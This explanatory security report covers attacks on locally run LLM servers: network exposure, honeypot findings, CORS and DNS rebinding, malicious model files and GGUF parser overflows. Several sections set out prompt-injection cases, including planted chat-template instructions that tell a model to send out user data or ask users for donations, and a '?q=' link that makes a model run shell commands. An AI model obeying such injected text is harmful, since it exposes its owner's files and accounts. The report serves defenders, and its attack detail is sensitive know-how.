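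People who build mistral.rs into their own Python or Rust programs get no sandbox unless they attach one. A developer could test a model from the command line, where the sandbox confines the model's commands, and then ship an application that runs them without a sandbox.

In `ask` mode, the server sends the approval question to the client that made the request. This works well when the client is honest and the model has been misled, but a malicious client can tell the model which command to run, require it to use a tool, and approve the request itself. To guard against such a client, the owner still needs `deny` mode, a sandbox or a way to keep the client out.

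### Tools from separate programs

MCP tools add another program to the chain. llama-server can read a list of MCP servers from a file, with `--mcp-servers-config`, or from the command line, with `--mcp-servers-json`. The format is compatible with the one the code editor Cursor uses, so an owner can reuse an existing list. Doing so also brings over every tool the editor had, including any the owner installed for one project and forgot.

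llama-server runs such MCP servers as child processes, which normally share its account and rights. What the model can do then depends on code from whoever wrote each MCP server. A tool might look much narrower than a shell and still provide one by mistake.

CVE-2025-15063 is a command injection flaw in Ollama MCP Server, a third-party program that makes Ollama available through MCP. In this kind of bug, a program builds a command by inserting text from outside, then passes it to the operating system. If the text contains characters with a special meaning, the system may treat part of it as a second command. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama MCP Server execAsync Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) traces the error to the `execAsync` method, which doesn't properly check the text before using it. An attacker can run code without logging in, with the rights of the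 account that runs the program.

Peter Girnus of Trend Research found the flaw, and Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates vulnerability reports, reported it to the vendor on 22 July 2025. Zero Day Initiative asked for a security contact later that month and for an update in November. In December it warned that it would publish the flaw, which it did on 9 January 2026. The only mitigation it could offer was to restrict interaction with the product.

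An owner who enables llama-server's `exec_shell_command` tool knows that the model can run commands, but an owner who uses a flawed MCP server may believe they have allowed only a few harmless functions. Prompt injection could make this worse, because the text passed to the vulnerable method might come from a model that has just read a stranger's document. If the client asks for approval, the user sees a request for a familiar tool, and the only warning may be a few odd characters in its argument.

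## How servers become reachable from the network and who attacks them

By default, llama-server, Ollama and LM Studio accept connections only from the machine they run on and require no password or key. An owner who opens one to other devices therefore usually gives access to anyone who can reach it over the network. At any one time, tens of thousands of Ollama servers are reachable from the internet. Researchers who put decoy servers online in 2026 recorded hundreds of thousands of requests. Most were only attempts to identify the server and its models, but a small number were attempts to steal keys or install cryptocurrency-mining software.

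### What the defaults are

Binding is the choice of network address on which a server listens. The three programs have similar defaults:

| Program | Default address and port | Authentication | Setting that opens it to other devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-server | 127.0.0.1, port 8080 | Off, but the owner can set API keys | `--host` |
| Ollama | 127.0.0.1, port 11434 | None built in | `OLLAMA_HOST` |
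| LM Studio | 127.0.0.1, port 1234 | Off, but the owner can require tokens | "Serve on Local Network" |

Published accounts of the default listening addresses conflict. Debian's manual page gives 127.0.0.1 for llama-server, while the security company Cyera has called 0.0.0.0 (every address the machine has) typical. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Ollama as publicly accessible in its default configuration.

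Both programs listen on the loopback address by default. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* confirm this for Ollama. Hou and colleagues seem to have merged two separate settings, the listening address and authentication. Ollama does ship without authentication, and its maintainers don't plan to add any, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). But this exposes the server to strangers on the network only after someone has changed the default address.

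It's harder to say whether 0.0.0.0 is typical. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that Ollama's documented setup for several users sets `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0`, so people who follow those instructions end up with it. Internet scans show that many owners open their servers, but not what share of owners do, because scans can't find the servers that stayed on loopback.

### Why people change the address

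People commonly open a server to the network so that they can use the model from a laptop or phone while it runs on a computer with a powerful graphics card. Setting the server's address to 0.0.0.0 is enough to allow this, but it also lets every other device on the network connect, including a guest's phone. Most home routers still block incoming IPv4 connections from the internet unless the owner forwards the server's port. With IPv6, each device can have its own public address, so protection depends on the firewall.

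People who use containers may expose a server to the network without typing 0.0.0.0. A container has its own loopback address, and if the server listens only there, even a browser on the host can't reach it. Container images therefore tend to make the server listen on every address inside the container, and Docker then forwards a port from the host. Unless the owner names an address, Docker opens that port on all the host's addresses. It also writes its own firewall rules, which can let traffic past a simple firewall that the owner expected to block it.

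Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that when a server runs in a container, standard port forwarding replaces each visitor's address with that of the container's gateway, without any error message. In the server's log, a stranger's requests would then show the same address as the owner's.

The third reason is that people share a machine. A research group or small company may buy or rent one computer with expensive graphics cards, and everyone needs to reach it over the network. Rented cloud machines often have public addresses, so a server listening on 0.0.0.0 can be reachable from the whole internet unless the provider's firewall blocks the port. SentinelLABS found that large cloud providers hosted 32 percent of exposed servers, and home and telecom networks hosted another 32 percent.

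Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that exposure on this scale comes from more than carelessness, because the software is designed for a trusted network that the owner has to provide. This seems right, though the owner still chooses which address the server listens on. A server could refuse to listen beyond loopback unless the owner has set a key, so the owner would have to decide on exposure and authentication together. Debian's manual page for llama-server describes no such check.

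### What a stranger can do through an open server

Ollama's interface doesn't distinguish the owner from anyone else who can reach the port. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, list its functions, all of which work without authentication:

| Function | API calls | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | `/api/version`, `/api/tags`, `/api/ps`, `/api/show` | Learn the software version, the installed and running models, and their prompt templates |
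| Run models | `/api/generate`, `/api/chat`, `/api/embed` | Use the owner's hardware, or cloud models that the server can reach |
| Add models | `/api/pull`, `/api/create`, `/api/copy` | Fill the disk, or make a model with altered instructions |
| Upload models | `/api/push` | Try to send a privately trained model elsewhere |
| Remove models | `/api/delete` | Delete a model with a single request |

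These calls work as designed, though the lack of authentication is listed as CVE-2025-63389. None of them is meant to read the owner's documents or run shell commands. To do either, an attacker needs a flaw in the server, such as CVE-2026-7482, which exposes parts of its memory, or another program that acts on the model's output.

Ollama's "tools" label means only that a model can generate requests for tools, which Ollama leaves to the client to run. SentinelLABS found the label on more than 48 percent of the Ollama hosts in its scans and concluded that these hosts could execute code and access other systems. This finding is less alarming than it sounds, because although some of the hosts may well be connected to programs that run the requested tools, the label doesn't show how many.

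Exposing a llama-server with built-in tools is much worse, because the server itself runs the tools. If the owner sets `--tools all` and `--host 0.0.0.0` without an API key, anyone who can reach the port can read files and run commands with the owner's rights. Enabling the tools also makes the CORS default stricter, but that doesn't prevent this access, because only browsers enforce CORS. Debian's manual page lists no similar limit on `--host`.

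### How many servers are exposed

Published counts of servers reachable from the internet range from about 12,000 to more than 300,000. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for default ports, page titles and other signs of 15 programs. SentinelLABS and Censys, which scans the internet continuously, combined 293 days of results. Ibrahim and colleagues took a snapshot from Shodan, a search engine similar to FOFA, and LeakIX used its own scanner. Cyera also published a count.

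| Source | Date | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Services of 15 kinds | 320,102 |
| The same search | 20 April 2025 | Ollama | 155,423 |
| The same search | 20 April 2025 | llama.cpp | 4,234 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Published January 2026 | Ollama hosts seen at any point in 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama without authentication | 12,269 |
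| Cyera | May 2026 | Exposed servers | About 300,000 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 4 July 2026 | Ollama | 32,723 |
| The same snapshot | 4 July 2026 | llama.cpp | 1,221 |

The largest count, from Hou and colleagues, covers much more than inference servers. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which are tools for writing and running code, and 15,219 copies of ComfyUI, which people use mainly to generate images. Ollama makes up just under half of the total.

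Much of the remaining difference comes from how long the researchers counted. SentinelLABS included every host it saw during the 293 days, though 36 percent of them, or about 63,000, appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations. Elzer and colleagues cite a similarly long count by Xu and colleagues, who found 152,137 Ollama endpoints over 362 days. They also cite a Shodan search that found nearly 20,000. Long counts can also count the same server several times, because home internet connections often change address.

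Cyera's figure is about nine times the number in Ibrahim and colleagues' snapshot from two months later. Exposure is unlikely to have fallen that far in two months, so the two figures probably measure different things. The snapshots are the better guide to how many Ollama servers are open at a given moment, and they suggest between 12,000 and 33,000.

Counts of exposed servers probably include some decoys, known as honeypots. In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) check for an open port, then for a reply typical of the program, such as Ollama's message that it is running, and finally ask for details of a model. A good honeypot would pass all three tests. The researchers confirmed one exposed Ollama server among 281.9 million IPv6 devices, but this doesn't show that exposure is rare, since most of the devices were routers.

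The counts also don't measure the risk to owners' files. A scanner usually can't tell which account runs the server, whether that account can open personal documents, or whether anyone has broken in. Some owners may have exposed their servers on purpose. The counts exclude servers that are open only to an office, university or home network, where a malicious or infected device could still reach them.

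### Scanning

Most traffic to an open server is reconnaissance, made up of automated requests that check what is there. Researchers study it with honeypots, which are decoy servers with no real users. Elzer and colleagues built Ollure, a honeypot that imitates Ollama without running a model. A simple version sends fixed replies. A fuller version tracks what each visitor has done, updates its list of models when a visitor "downloads" one, and can repeat a phrase or do basic arithmetic. Both versions copy the delays of a real server, such as 52 to 54 seconds to load a model that isn't in memory.

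The researchers ran one decoy of each kind in a cloud data centre in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. In those 84 days, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 866 per decoy per day. Of these requests, 79 percent were queries about the server or its models, 19 percent were prompts for model output, and 1.4 percent were attempts to add, upload or delete models. A typical visitor sent a decoy two or three requests, but one sent more than 63,000.

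Even the requests for output were mostly tests. More than half were arithmetic problems, such as seven times eight, and many others asked the model to repeat a number or reverse a string of letters. A correct answer shows the visitor that a working model is behind the port, and may also help them avoid honeypots.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026 (*Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*). Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these sessions (88 percent) in eleven days from 28 December. The attackers using these addresses sent harmless prompts such as "hi" to more than 73 model endpoints, in OpenAI and Google request formats. GreyNoise believes they were looking for badly configured servers that would pass requests on to paid commercial models.

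GreyNoise judged this to be a professional attacker building a list of targets, partly because both addresses had a history of trying to exploit other software, targeting more than 200 vulnerabilities between them. That history makes an innocent purpose less likely, although different people can use a rented server at different times. GreyNoise attributed a smaller campaign, in which 62 addresses tried to make servers connect to outside machines, to security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though it thought some of them were going too far.

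Scanners may find an exposed server quickly. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran decoys for Ollama and other AI services on one machine for eight weeks in mid-2026, and the first probes arrived within hours. Many visitors were well-known scanning services, and 71 percent of the 2,342 addresses sent a single request. A server exposed for just one evening could therefore end up in a search engine's index, where anyone can find it later.

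### Theft of computing time

A stranger who finds an open server can use its model for free while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. SentinelLABS notes that such servers are attractive for producing spam, phishing messages and disinformation because no provider monitors for abuse or limits the volume. It identified about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87 percent of the time on average. The owner might notice only that answers have become slower. If the server can also use paid cloud models, the stranger may run up a bill or exhaust the owner's quota.

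Visitors to Ollure named cloud models in 9,621 requests for output and tried 501 times to download abliterated models, whose weights have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Another 172 requests told the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, two more capable models. One possible explanation is that someone was reselling access to other people's servers under a better model's name.

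The decoys received few requests for real work, including only 51 for code. This is weak evidence that theft is rare, because someone who wants useful code or a thousand phishing emails will leave as soon as a decoy fails to produce them. Measuring theft properly would require logs from real exposed servers or decoys that run a real model, though such decoys could produce the output attackers want.

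### Attempts on the host

A small share of the requests were attempts to access the machine running the model. In 55 download requests to Ollure, visitors replaced the model name with a path to files such as cloud credentials, SSH private keys and the system's password file. Others put file paths in upload requests to exploit CVE-2024-39722, an older Ollama flaw that can reveal which files exist on the server.

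Another method was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker chooses. The server may be able to reach places the attacker can't, such as other programs on the same machine or the internal address from which a cloud machine gets its credentials. Ten download requests were for internal addresses. Most of the requests for outside addresses used a testing service that lets the sender see whether the server connected.

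Some attackers also put shell scripts into a Modelfile, the text that defines an Ollama model's starting point, settings and instructions. At least one script tried to install XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. A Modelfile has no instruction for running shell commands, so these scripts would probably have done nothing on a real server. One source in Russia sent many requests labelled with CVE numbers, some of which don't exist or belong to unrelated flaws. Attackers who guess like this may not be very skilled, but guessing takes almost no effort, and one correct guess is enough to compromise an outdated server.

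A subtler attack targets a server's users by tampering with its models. In 29 requests, visitors tried to create a model with the same name as an official one, and 27 requests contained instructions that would make a model ask its users for a Bitcoin donation. Another request added a line to a model's template telling it to send user data to an outside website. Ollama can't carry out such an instruction on its own. But if the owner's code editor uses the altered model and gives it file and network tools, the model could follow the instruction and access the owner's files, even without a flaw in the server.

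The most sophisticated attack in these studies targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that offers one interface to models from many providers. LiteLLM can test its connection to an MCP server by starting the server with a command specified in the request. Three addresses sent Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy 601 requests that used this feature to deliver a program for stealing credentials. The program was designed to search running processes for about 80 environment variables, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, and then to search configuration files and stores of secrets. A second version appeared three days later and could also request identity tokens from Microsoft's cloud and explore Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

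The program would have returned what it found inside LiteLLM's normal reply, disguised as the description of a tool, so a firewall that watches for unusual outgoing connections would have missed it. The decoy ran none of this code, so the study doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. An attacker could use the same program, with few changes, on an exposed llama-server with `exec_shell_command` turned on.

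## How a web page can reach a server on the same machine

A web page can reach a server that listens only on the loopback address, because the page's code runs in the owner's browser, on the same machine. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but a server can waive this protection, and an attacker can sometimes get around it. In a 2025 study of 14 local AI programs, a malicious page could exploit eight. One was llama-server, which in August 2026 still let any website read its answers by default unless the owner had turned on tools.

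### What the same-origin rule blocks

An origin is the combination of a scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), a host name and a port. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read data from another. Ollama at `127.0.0.1:11434` and llama-server at `127.0.0.1:8080` have different origins because their ports differ, and an outside website has a different origin from both.

A server can use CORS headers to let pages from other origins read its replies. *Private by Design or Exposed by Default* (Duma, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, explains how browsers apply these headers. The browser sends the page's origin to the server in an `Origin` header, which the page's code can't change. The server's reply can name the origins that may read it. If the page's origin isn't among them, the browser withholds the reply from the page.

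By that point the server has already acted on the request. The browser therefore asks the server for permission, in a separate message called a preflight, before sending requests that a simple web form couldn't send.

| Request from a page on another website | Server allows no other origins | Server allows every origin |
|---|---|---|
| GET, or POST labelled as plain text | The browser sends it, but the page can't read the reply | The browser sends it and the page can read the reply |
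| POST labelled as JSON, DELETE, or a request with an API key | The browser asks first and doesn't send it | The browser asks first, then sends it, and the page can read the reply |

Even a server that allows no other origins can therefore be at risk from simple requests, because a request can delete something even if the page can't read the reply. This attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF). LocalAI, another local server, had a CSRF flaw (CVE-2024-5616) that let an outside page delete the user's models.

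If a server allows every origin, any page the owner visits could send prompts to the model and read the answers, even if the server listens only on the loopback address. Some tutorials wrongly say that this configuration is safe.

### How DNS rebinding works

Strict CORS settings don't stop DNS rebinding, an attack that makes the browser treat the local server as part of the attacker's website. It exploits the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into IP addresses. The same-origin rule compares names and ignores the addresses behind them. An attack on llama-server would go like this:

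1. The attacker registers a name, such as `attacker.example`, and controls the DNS server that answers for it. They also run a website on port 8080, because the port has to match llama-server's.
2. The owner visits the site. The attacker's DNS server gives the site's real address and tells the browser to remember it only briefly.
3. The browser loads the page and runs its script.
4. The script sends another request to `attacker.example`. The browser looks up the name again, and this time the DNS server answers 127.0.0.1.
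5. The browser sends the request to llama-server. The scheme, name and port haven't changed, so it lets the script read the reply.
6. The script passes the reply to another server that the attacker controls.

In a faster version, the DNS server gives both addresses at once. The attacker's website delivers the page and then refuses further connections, so the browser falls back to the second address.

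The server can detect the attack from the `Host` header, where the browser puts the name it is trying to reach. The header contains `localhost` or `127.0.0.1` in a request from the owner's chat program, but `attacker.example` in a rebound request. A script can't change this header, and if the attacker used a different name, the browser would treat it as a different origin. The server can therefore stop the attack by rejecting unfamiliar names.

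Ollama didn't have this check in early 2024. NCC Group, a security company, showed that a malicious site could use rebinding to list a user's models, retrieve the contents of files and make the server unavailable. Miggo's vulnerability database lists version 0.1.29 as the first release to fix the flaw, CVE-2024-28224. Itach and Luz (2026) report in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that Ollama now accepts `localhost`, the machine's own name and names with certain local endings, such as `.local`, but that a common setting turns the check off.

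### Tests of 14 programs

Duma attacked 14 popular programs in the spring of 2025, using Firefox and Chrome on Linux and Windows 11. Most ran with default settings, but Duma had to switch on the servers in Jan, LM Studio and GPT4All, and started llama.cpp with extra options that enabled more of its functions.

Ten programs accepted a request with an unrelated domain in the `Host` header. Three of the ten also allowed every origin, so a page could attack them without DNS rebinding. A malicious page could run prompts and list the installed models on eight of the ten.

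| Program | Route | What else a page could do | Fixed by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4All | Rebinding | Read documents the user had added | No |
| Jan | Rebinding | Read saved chats | Yes, in 0.6.0 |
| Text Generation WebUI | Rebinding | Read and change chats, change settings, install models | Yes, in 3.1 |
| LocalAI | Rebinding | Install and delete models | No |
| LM Studio | Rebinding | Nothing further found | No |
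| llama.cpp | Either | Read the server's configuration; with extra options, read the latest chat and write files to a chosen folder | No |
| Llamafile | Either | Nothing further found | No |
| vLLM | Either | Nothing further found | No |

The GPT4All result is the most worrying for someone with private files. GPT4All can answer questions about documents that the user has added to its LocalDocs feature. Once the user had linked those documents to the server, Duma's page could prompt the model to summarise them without needing a tool for opening files, and the answer included their contents.

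llama.cpp's list of models sometimes included folder paths that revealed the user's name on the computer. Reading the latest chat required the `--slots` option, which shows what the server is working on. Debian's August 2026 manual page lists that option as on by default, though it doesn't say whether the output still includes the text of chats.

The attacks took one or two seconds without rebinding and 7 to 15 seconds with it. Someone could plausibly stay on a page that long.

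NextChat and LobeChat also accepted the foreign hostname, but the attacker saw only an empty session. Both apps keep chats in browser storage tied to the original address, and a rebound page can't open that storage. Open WebUI was safe because it required a login, and AnythingLLM because it required an API key. Chatbox had no server to attack. Msty passed its requests to a copy of Ollama that already had the fix.

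Duma reported the problems to eight projects in April and May 2025, and all but GPT4All replied. Most were reluctant to make changes or dismissed the risk. By the end of June, only Jan and Text Generation WebUI had released fixes, and vLLM's maintainers were working on one. Jan's developers followed all of Duma's recommendations and began requiring an API key, which their program hadn't supported before.

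The attacks depended on programs using their usual ports and on browsers without script blockers, so some real users would have been safe from them. But Duma didn't test for CSRF, so the study may have missed weaknesses in some of the programs.

### llama-server's settings in August 2026

llama.cpp's release notes record the addition of options for controlling CORS in llama-server. By default, the server allows every origin by copying the page's origin into its reply, and it also allows credentials, such as cookies. Browsers don't accept a general "everyone" setting for requests with credentials, so copying the origin makes the server more permissive than a plain wildcard would. This matters little if the owner uses an API key, because a browser doesn't attach one automatically. It could matter if the owner has put a login page that uses cookies in front of the server.

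The narrower default, which allows only pages from `localhost`, applies with built-in tools, MCP servers or `--agent`. In August 2026, llama.cpp's *doc* added an explanation of these defaults to the server's README, with a recommended setting for each kind of deployment.

The narrower setting stops an ordinary website from calling `read_file` and reading the result, which is the easiest attack. It leaves several others:

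- **Other local pages.** Any page from `localhost` still has permission, including one from a stranger's project that the owner is trying out on another port.
- **Requests that don't need a reply.** Debian's manual page describes which origins the server names in its reply, but doesn't say that it refuses requests from the rest. If the server accepts JSON labelled as plain text, a page could run a shell command without seeing the output, and the command itself could send a file to the attacker.
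- **DNS rebinding.** The browser thinks the page and the server share an origin, so it doesn't consult the CORS headers. llama.cpp accepted any `Host` header in Duma's tests, and the August manual page lists no option for restricting it.
- **The owner's own settings.** The restriction is only a default. An owner who once set `--cors-origins` to `*` to make a browser extension work may have left it that way.

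If llama-server still doesn't check the `Host` header, rebinding is the most serious of these, because a page could use every enabled tool and read the results. An API key would prevent this, because the attacker's page doesn't have the key and can't read it from the web interface's storage, which belongs to a different origin.

### A link that submits a prompt

In July 2026, Corona reported an attack that an API key doesn't stop. If the address that the browser opens contains a value called `q`, llama-server's web interface starts a new conversation with that text as the first message and submits it automatically. An attacker can therefore put a prompt in a link and wait for the owner to click it.

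The feature has a legitimate use with Firefox's AI tools, which can open a chatbot with a prompt already written. A contributor to llama.cpp (2025) added it in October and checked that it worked with those tools. A malicious link can do little more than waste computing time if the model has no tools, but if the owner has enabled `exec_shell_command`, an attacker can use the message to ask the model to run a command on the laptop.

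By default the user still has to approve the command, and a request that appears just after they click an unfamiliar link should look suspicious. But if the user has permanently allowed the shell tool, one click may be enough to run the command. This attack is easier than hiding an instruction in a document, because the text reaches the model as the user's own message, with little to mark it as untrusted.

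The API key doesn't help because the link opens the real web interface. If the owner has already entered the key there, the interface attaches it to the attacker's message like any other. CORS and `Host` checks don't help either, since the request comes from the real interface and uses the expected hostname. Corona suggests turning off the web interface, leaving tools off, keeping confirmation on, or using a sandbox.

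Corona filed a public issue, as the project's security policy requires. It is unclear whether the developers have fixed the problem. Debian's manual page from the following month lists an option to turn off the whole web interface but none to stop automatic submission.

OpenAI had already fixed a similar problem in ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025 and everyone had the fix by the end of the month. The fix uses `Sec-Fetch-Site`, a header in which the browser indicates whether another website led to the request. A simpler solution for llama-server would be to fill in the message and wait for the user to press Enter.

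Open WebUI withstood Duma's attacks because of its login but was later found to have a related flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54007 Detail*, before version 0.9.6 an outside site could write and submit a prompt in a logged-in user's session. The login kept attackers from opening their own session but not from using the victim's.

### What browser permission prompts block

Browser makers have tried to protect all local servers, including those with no checks of their own. Google's first attempt, Private Network Access, required the browser to get a local server's permission before letting a public website contact it. Researchers found ways around this, such as using the address 0.0.0.0, which Linux and macOS treat as the machine itself. Google put the plan on hold in 2024 because of compatibility problems.

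Its successor, Local Network Access, instead asks the user for permission before a public website can contact a server on the user's machine or home network. When Duma finished the thesis in June 2025, browsers had no working defence against DNS rebinding. Chrome turned on the permission prompts by default in version 142, in October 2025. Only a page loaded securely, which for a public site means over HTTPS, can request this permission.

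Chrome bases the check on the IP address it connects to, so pointing a domain name at a different address doesn't avoid it. A rebinding page normally has to use plain HTTP to match the local server, so Chrome should block its requests without asking the user. An ordinary cross-origin attack can come from an HTTPS page, and then whether Chrome allows the requests depends on the user's answer. Someone who has just installed a local AI program might well click "Allow" when a site offers to connect to it.

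The prompts don't stop malicious links, because following a link to the web interface is an ordinary page visit. They also don't protect people whose browsers lack the feature, so a server still needs its own checks.

### The NemoClaw flaw

NemoClaw is an NVIDIA tool that runs OpenClaw, an AI agent, in a sandbox. In February 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenClaw Patch Prevents Malicious Websites From Hijacking AI Agents* reported on flaws in OpenClaw that let a site take control of a developer's agent without any action by the user.

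NemoClaw's own flaw, CVE-2026-65105, comes from how it sets up Ollama. The sandbox runs in a container, which can't reach Ollama on the host's loopback address, so NemoClaw makes Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that the problem occurs when Ollama runs on a Windows host. During installation, NemoClaw displays a message that it is using Ollama on `localhost`, which is true but omits that other devices can also connect.

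Itach and Luz found that Ollama skips its `Host` check whenever it listens on an address other than loopback. This may be because a server on a network can have names that Ollama's developers couldn't predict. Without the `Host` check, only the CORS check remains, and it accepts any request whose `Origin` and `Host` headers match. A rebinding attack passes the CORS check because both headers contain the attacker's domain.

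This setting reintroduces the 2024 weakness, and the problem isn't limited to NemoClaw. Anyone who sets `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0` to use a model from their phone also turns off the defence against DNS rebinding. Their home router may keep strangers from connecting directly, but it doesn't stop a web page open on the computer running Ollama, because that page is already behind the router.

A page that gets through can use all of Ollama's functions, including uploading models under the victim's account. The researchers focused on making a lasting change to the agent's model. Adding instructions to the model's stored system prompt didn't work, because OpenClaw replaces that prompt with its own. Instead, they added the instructions to the chat template, which Ollama applies to every conversation. In their demonstration, the agent first answered a question normally. After they opened the malicious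 page, its next answer to the same question contained text they had planted.

They say that a single visit is enough, but they don't name the browser they used or mention a permission prompt. The demonstration is good evidence that Ollama doesn't block the attack in this configuration, but weak evidence that it would work in an up-to-date version of Chrome.

NemoClaw's sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can do to the computer's own files. It doesn't protect the company code, cloud accounts and messages that the owner has allowed the agent to use.

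## Code execution through model files, server code and updates

An attacker can run code inside an inference server, with the permissions of the account that started it, in four main ways: model files and templates that contain programs, errors in the code that reads GGUF files, errors in the code that handles requests, and updates that the server installs without checking who made them. The evidence for these is uneven. A malicious Python template can run a command with only a few lines of text, while the researchers who found llama-server's most serious recent memory-safety errors demonstrated much less than a complete attack.

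### Pickle files run code while they load

An attacker's simplest route to running code is a malicious model file, which doesn't need a software bug to work. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for machine learning, traditionally saves models as pickle files, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and one kind of instruction calls a Python function that the file names, with arguments that the file supplies. This lets pickle restore almost any object, but it also lets whoever made the file run a shell command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model produces any output, and with the permissions of the user who opened the file.

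A program can protect itself by limiting which functions a pickle may call. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. A flaw in the code that enforces the limit can defeat it. In versions before 2.6, one such flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a file run code even when the programmer had asked for the restricted mode. A safer choice is a format with no instructions for calling functions, such as safetensors or GGUF.

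Running GGUF models in llama-server doesn't involve loading pickle files. A user may still load one when converting an older PyTorch model to GGUF, or when trying a model in a Python program that accepts several formats.

### Chat templates that can reach Python

A GGUF file normally contains one small program, the chat template, written in Jinja, which began as a Python library for building web pages. In Jinja's ordinary mode, a template can look up the attributes of the Python objects it works with. Starting from a piece of text, it can find the text's type, then other types the program has loaded, and eventually a function that runs commands. Jinja also has a sandboxed mode that blocks these lookups, but the programmer has to turn it on.

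The developers of SGLang, an inference server written in Python, used the ordinary mode in one part of their code. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* traces the flaw to the function that prepares templates for reranking, which means scoring documents by how well they match a question. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which the victim downloads a model with a malicious template from a site such as Hugging Face and loads it. The attacker's Python code runs on the server only when a request reaches `/v1/rerank` and SGLang renders the template. An ordinary request from a legitimate user is enough, so the attacker doesn't need to be able to reach the server.

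CERT/CC (2026), which coordinates vulnerability reports, published the flaw on 20 April and recommended using Jinja's `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`. The developers had not sent it a response or a patch by then. Wiz lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so 0.5.11 probably contains a fix. The flaw's CVSS score of 9.8 is calculated as if no user had to take part, although someone has to load the attacker's model. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted on the day of publication that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could automate the attack.

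The Hacker News compares the flaw to an earlier one, CVE-2024-34359, in llama_cpp_python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp. It also notes that vLLM's developers had already fixed a less severe weakness in the same area in late 2025.

The llama_cpp_python case is the most relevant to people who run local models. llama-server processes templates with its own C++ code, which has no Python objects for a template to access, so the same GGUF file could be harmless there but run commands in a Python program built on the same engine. The fact that a program uses llama.cpp therefore doesn't show that it handles templates safely. A properly sandboxed template can still plant instructions in every prompt, as the attack on NemoClaw did.

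### How a GGUF file can cause an undersized buffer

To work out how much memory a model's weights need, llama.cpp's GGUF parser rounds the size of each weight array in the file up to a multiple of 32 bytes (unless the file specifies another number) and adds the sizes together. Until July 2025, it didn't check whether the total fitted in the variable that stored it, a vulnerability listed as CVE-2025-53630.

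The real variable has 64 bits, but a smaller one makes the problem easier to follow. An 8-bit variable can hold numbers from 0 to 255. If a sum reaches 256, the variable starts again from 0, like a car's odometer. This is an integer overflow. Suppose a malicious file lists two arrays:

| Array | Claimed size | Claimed position | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 bytes | 0 | 0 | 192 |
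| B | 96 bytes | 192 | 192 | 288 − 256 = 32 |

The parser then makes a series of reasonable decisions based on a wrong number:

1. It checks that each array's claimed position matches the total so far. Both do, because the total doesn't overflow until after B's check.
2. It reserves a buffer of 32 bytes, though the arrays claim 288.
3. It records that B starts 192 bytes from the beginning of the buffer, which is 160 bytes past its end.
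4. When the program later uses B, it reads or overwrites whatever else it keeps at that place in memory.

The missing check is one comparison before each addition. In the 8-bit example, the parser would reject the file if B's size were greater than 255 minus the current total.

The advisory on GitHub includes a test file that does the same with full-size numbers. The sizes listed for its two arrays add up to 2⁶⁴ + 1,024 bytes, so the parser reserves 1,024 bytes. The second array's position is about 15 quintillion bytes past the start of the buffer, where there is no usable memory, and the test program crashed when it tried to read the array.

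The advisory proves that the memory error was real, but not that a model file could take over llama-server. The test caused only a crash. To execute code, an attacker would have to choose sizes that put an array on top of something useful, such as the address of a function, and then get the program to write there. The test also used a small example program instead of llama-server, and the undersized buffer appears only if the calling program has the parser load the arrays' contents along with their descriptions.

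The *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10 July 2025 as the flaw's publication date. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) gives b5854 as the first fixed build.

### Other flaws in reading GGUF files

The fix for CVE-2025-53630 missed some places where the same mistake could happen. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), another overflow in the same function produced a buffer that was too small, and the program then copied at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the buffer's end. This is more useful to an attacker than the earlier flaw's test file, because the attacker chooses what to write into the neighbouring memory. Build b8146 fixed this second overflow.

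A third overflow, CVE-2026-33298, occurred when llama.cpp multiplied an array's dimensions to find its size. In the 8-bit example, an array of 16 by 17 bytes needs 272 bytes, but the variable would hold the value 16. VulDB's *ggml-org llama.cpp up to 55abc39/up to 55d4206c8 GGUF File Parser ggml_nbytes heap-based* describes a file that made the size function return about 4 MB for an array whose stated dimensions would require exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Build b7824 fixed the error. Cisco Talos had reported an integer overflow in an earlier version of the parser in 2024, so this small area of code has had at least four such errors in three years.

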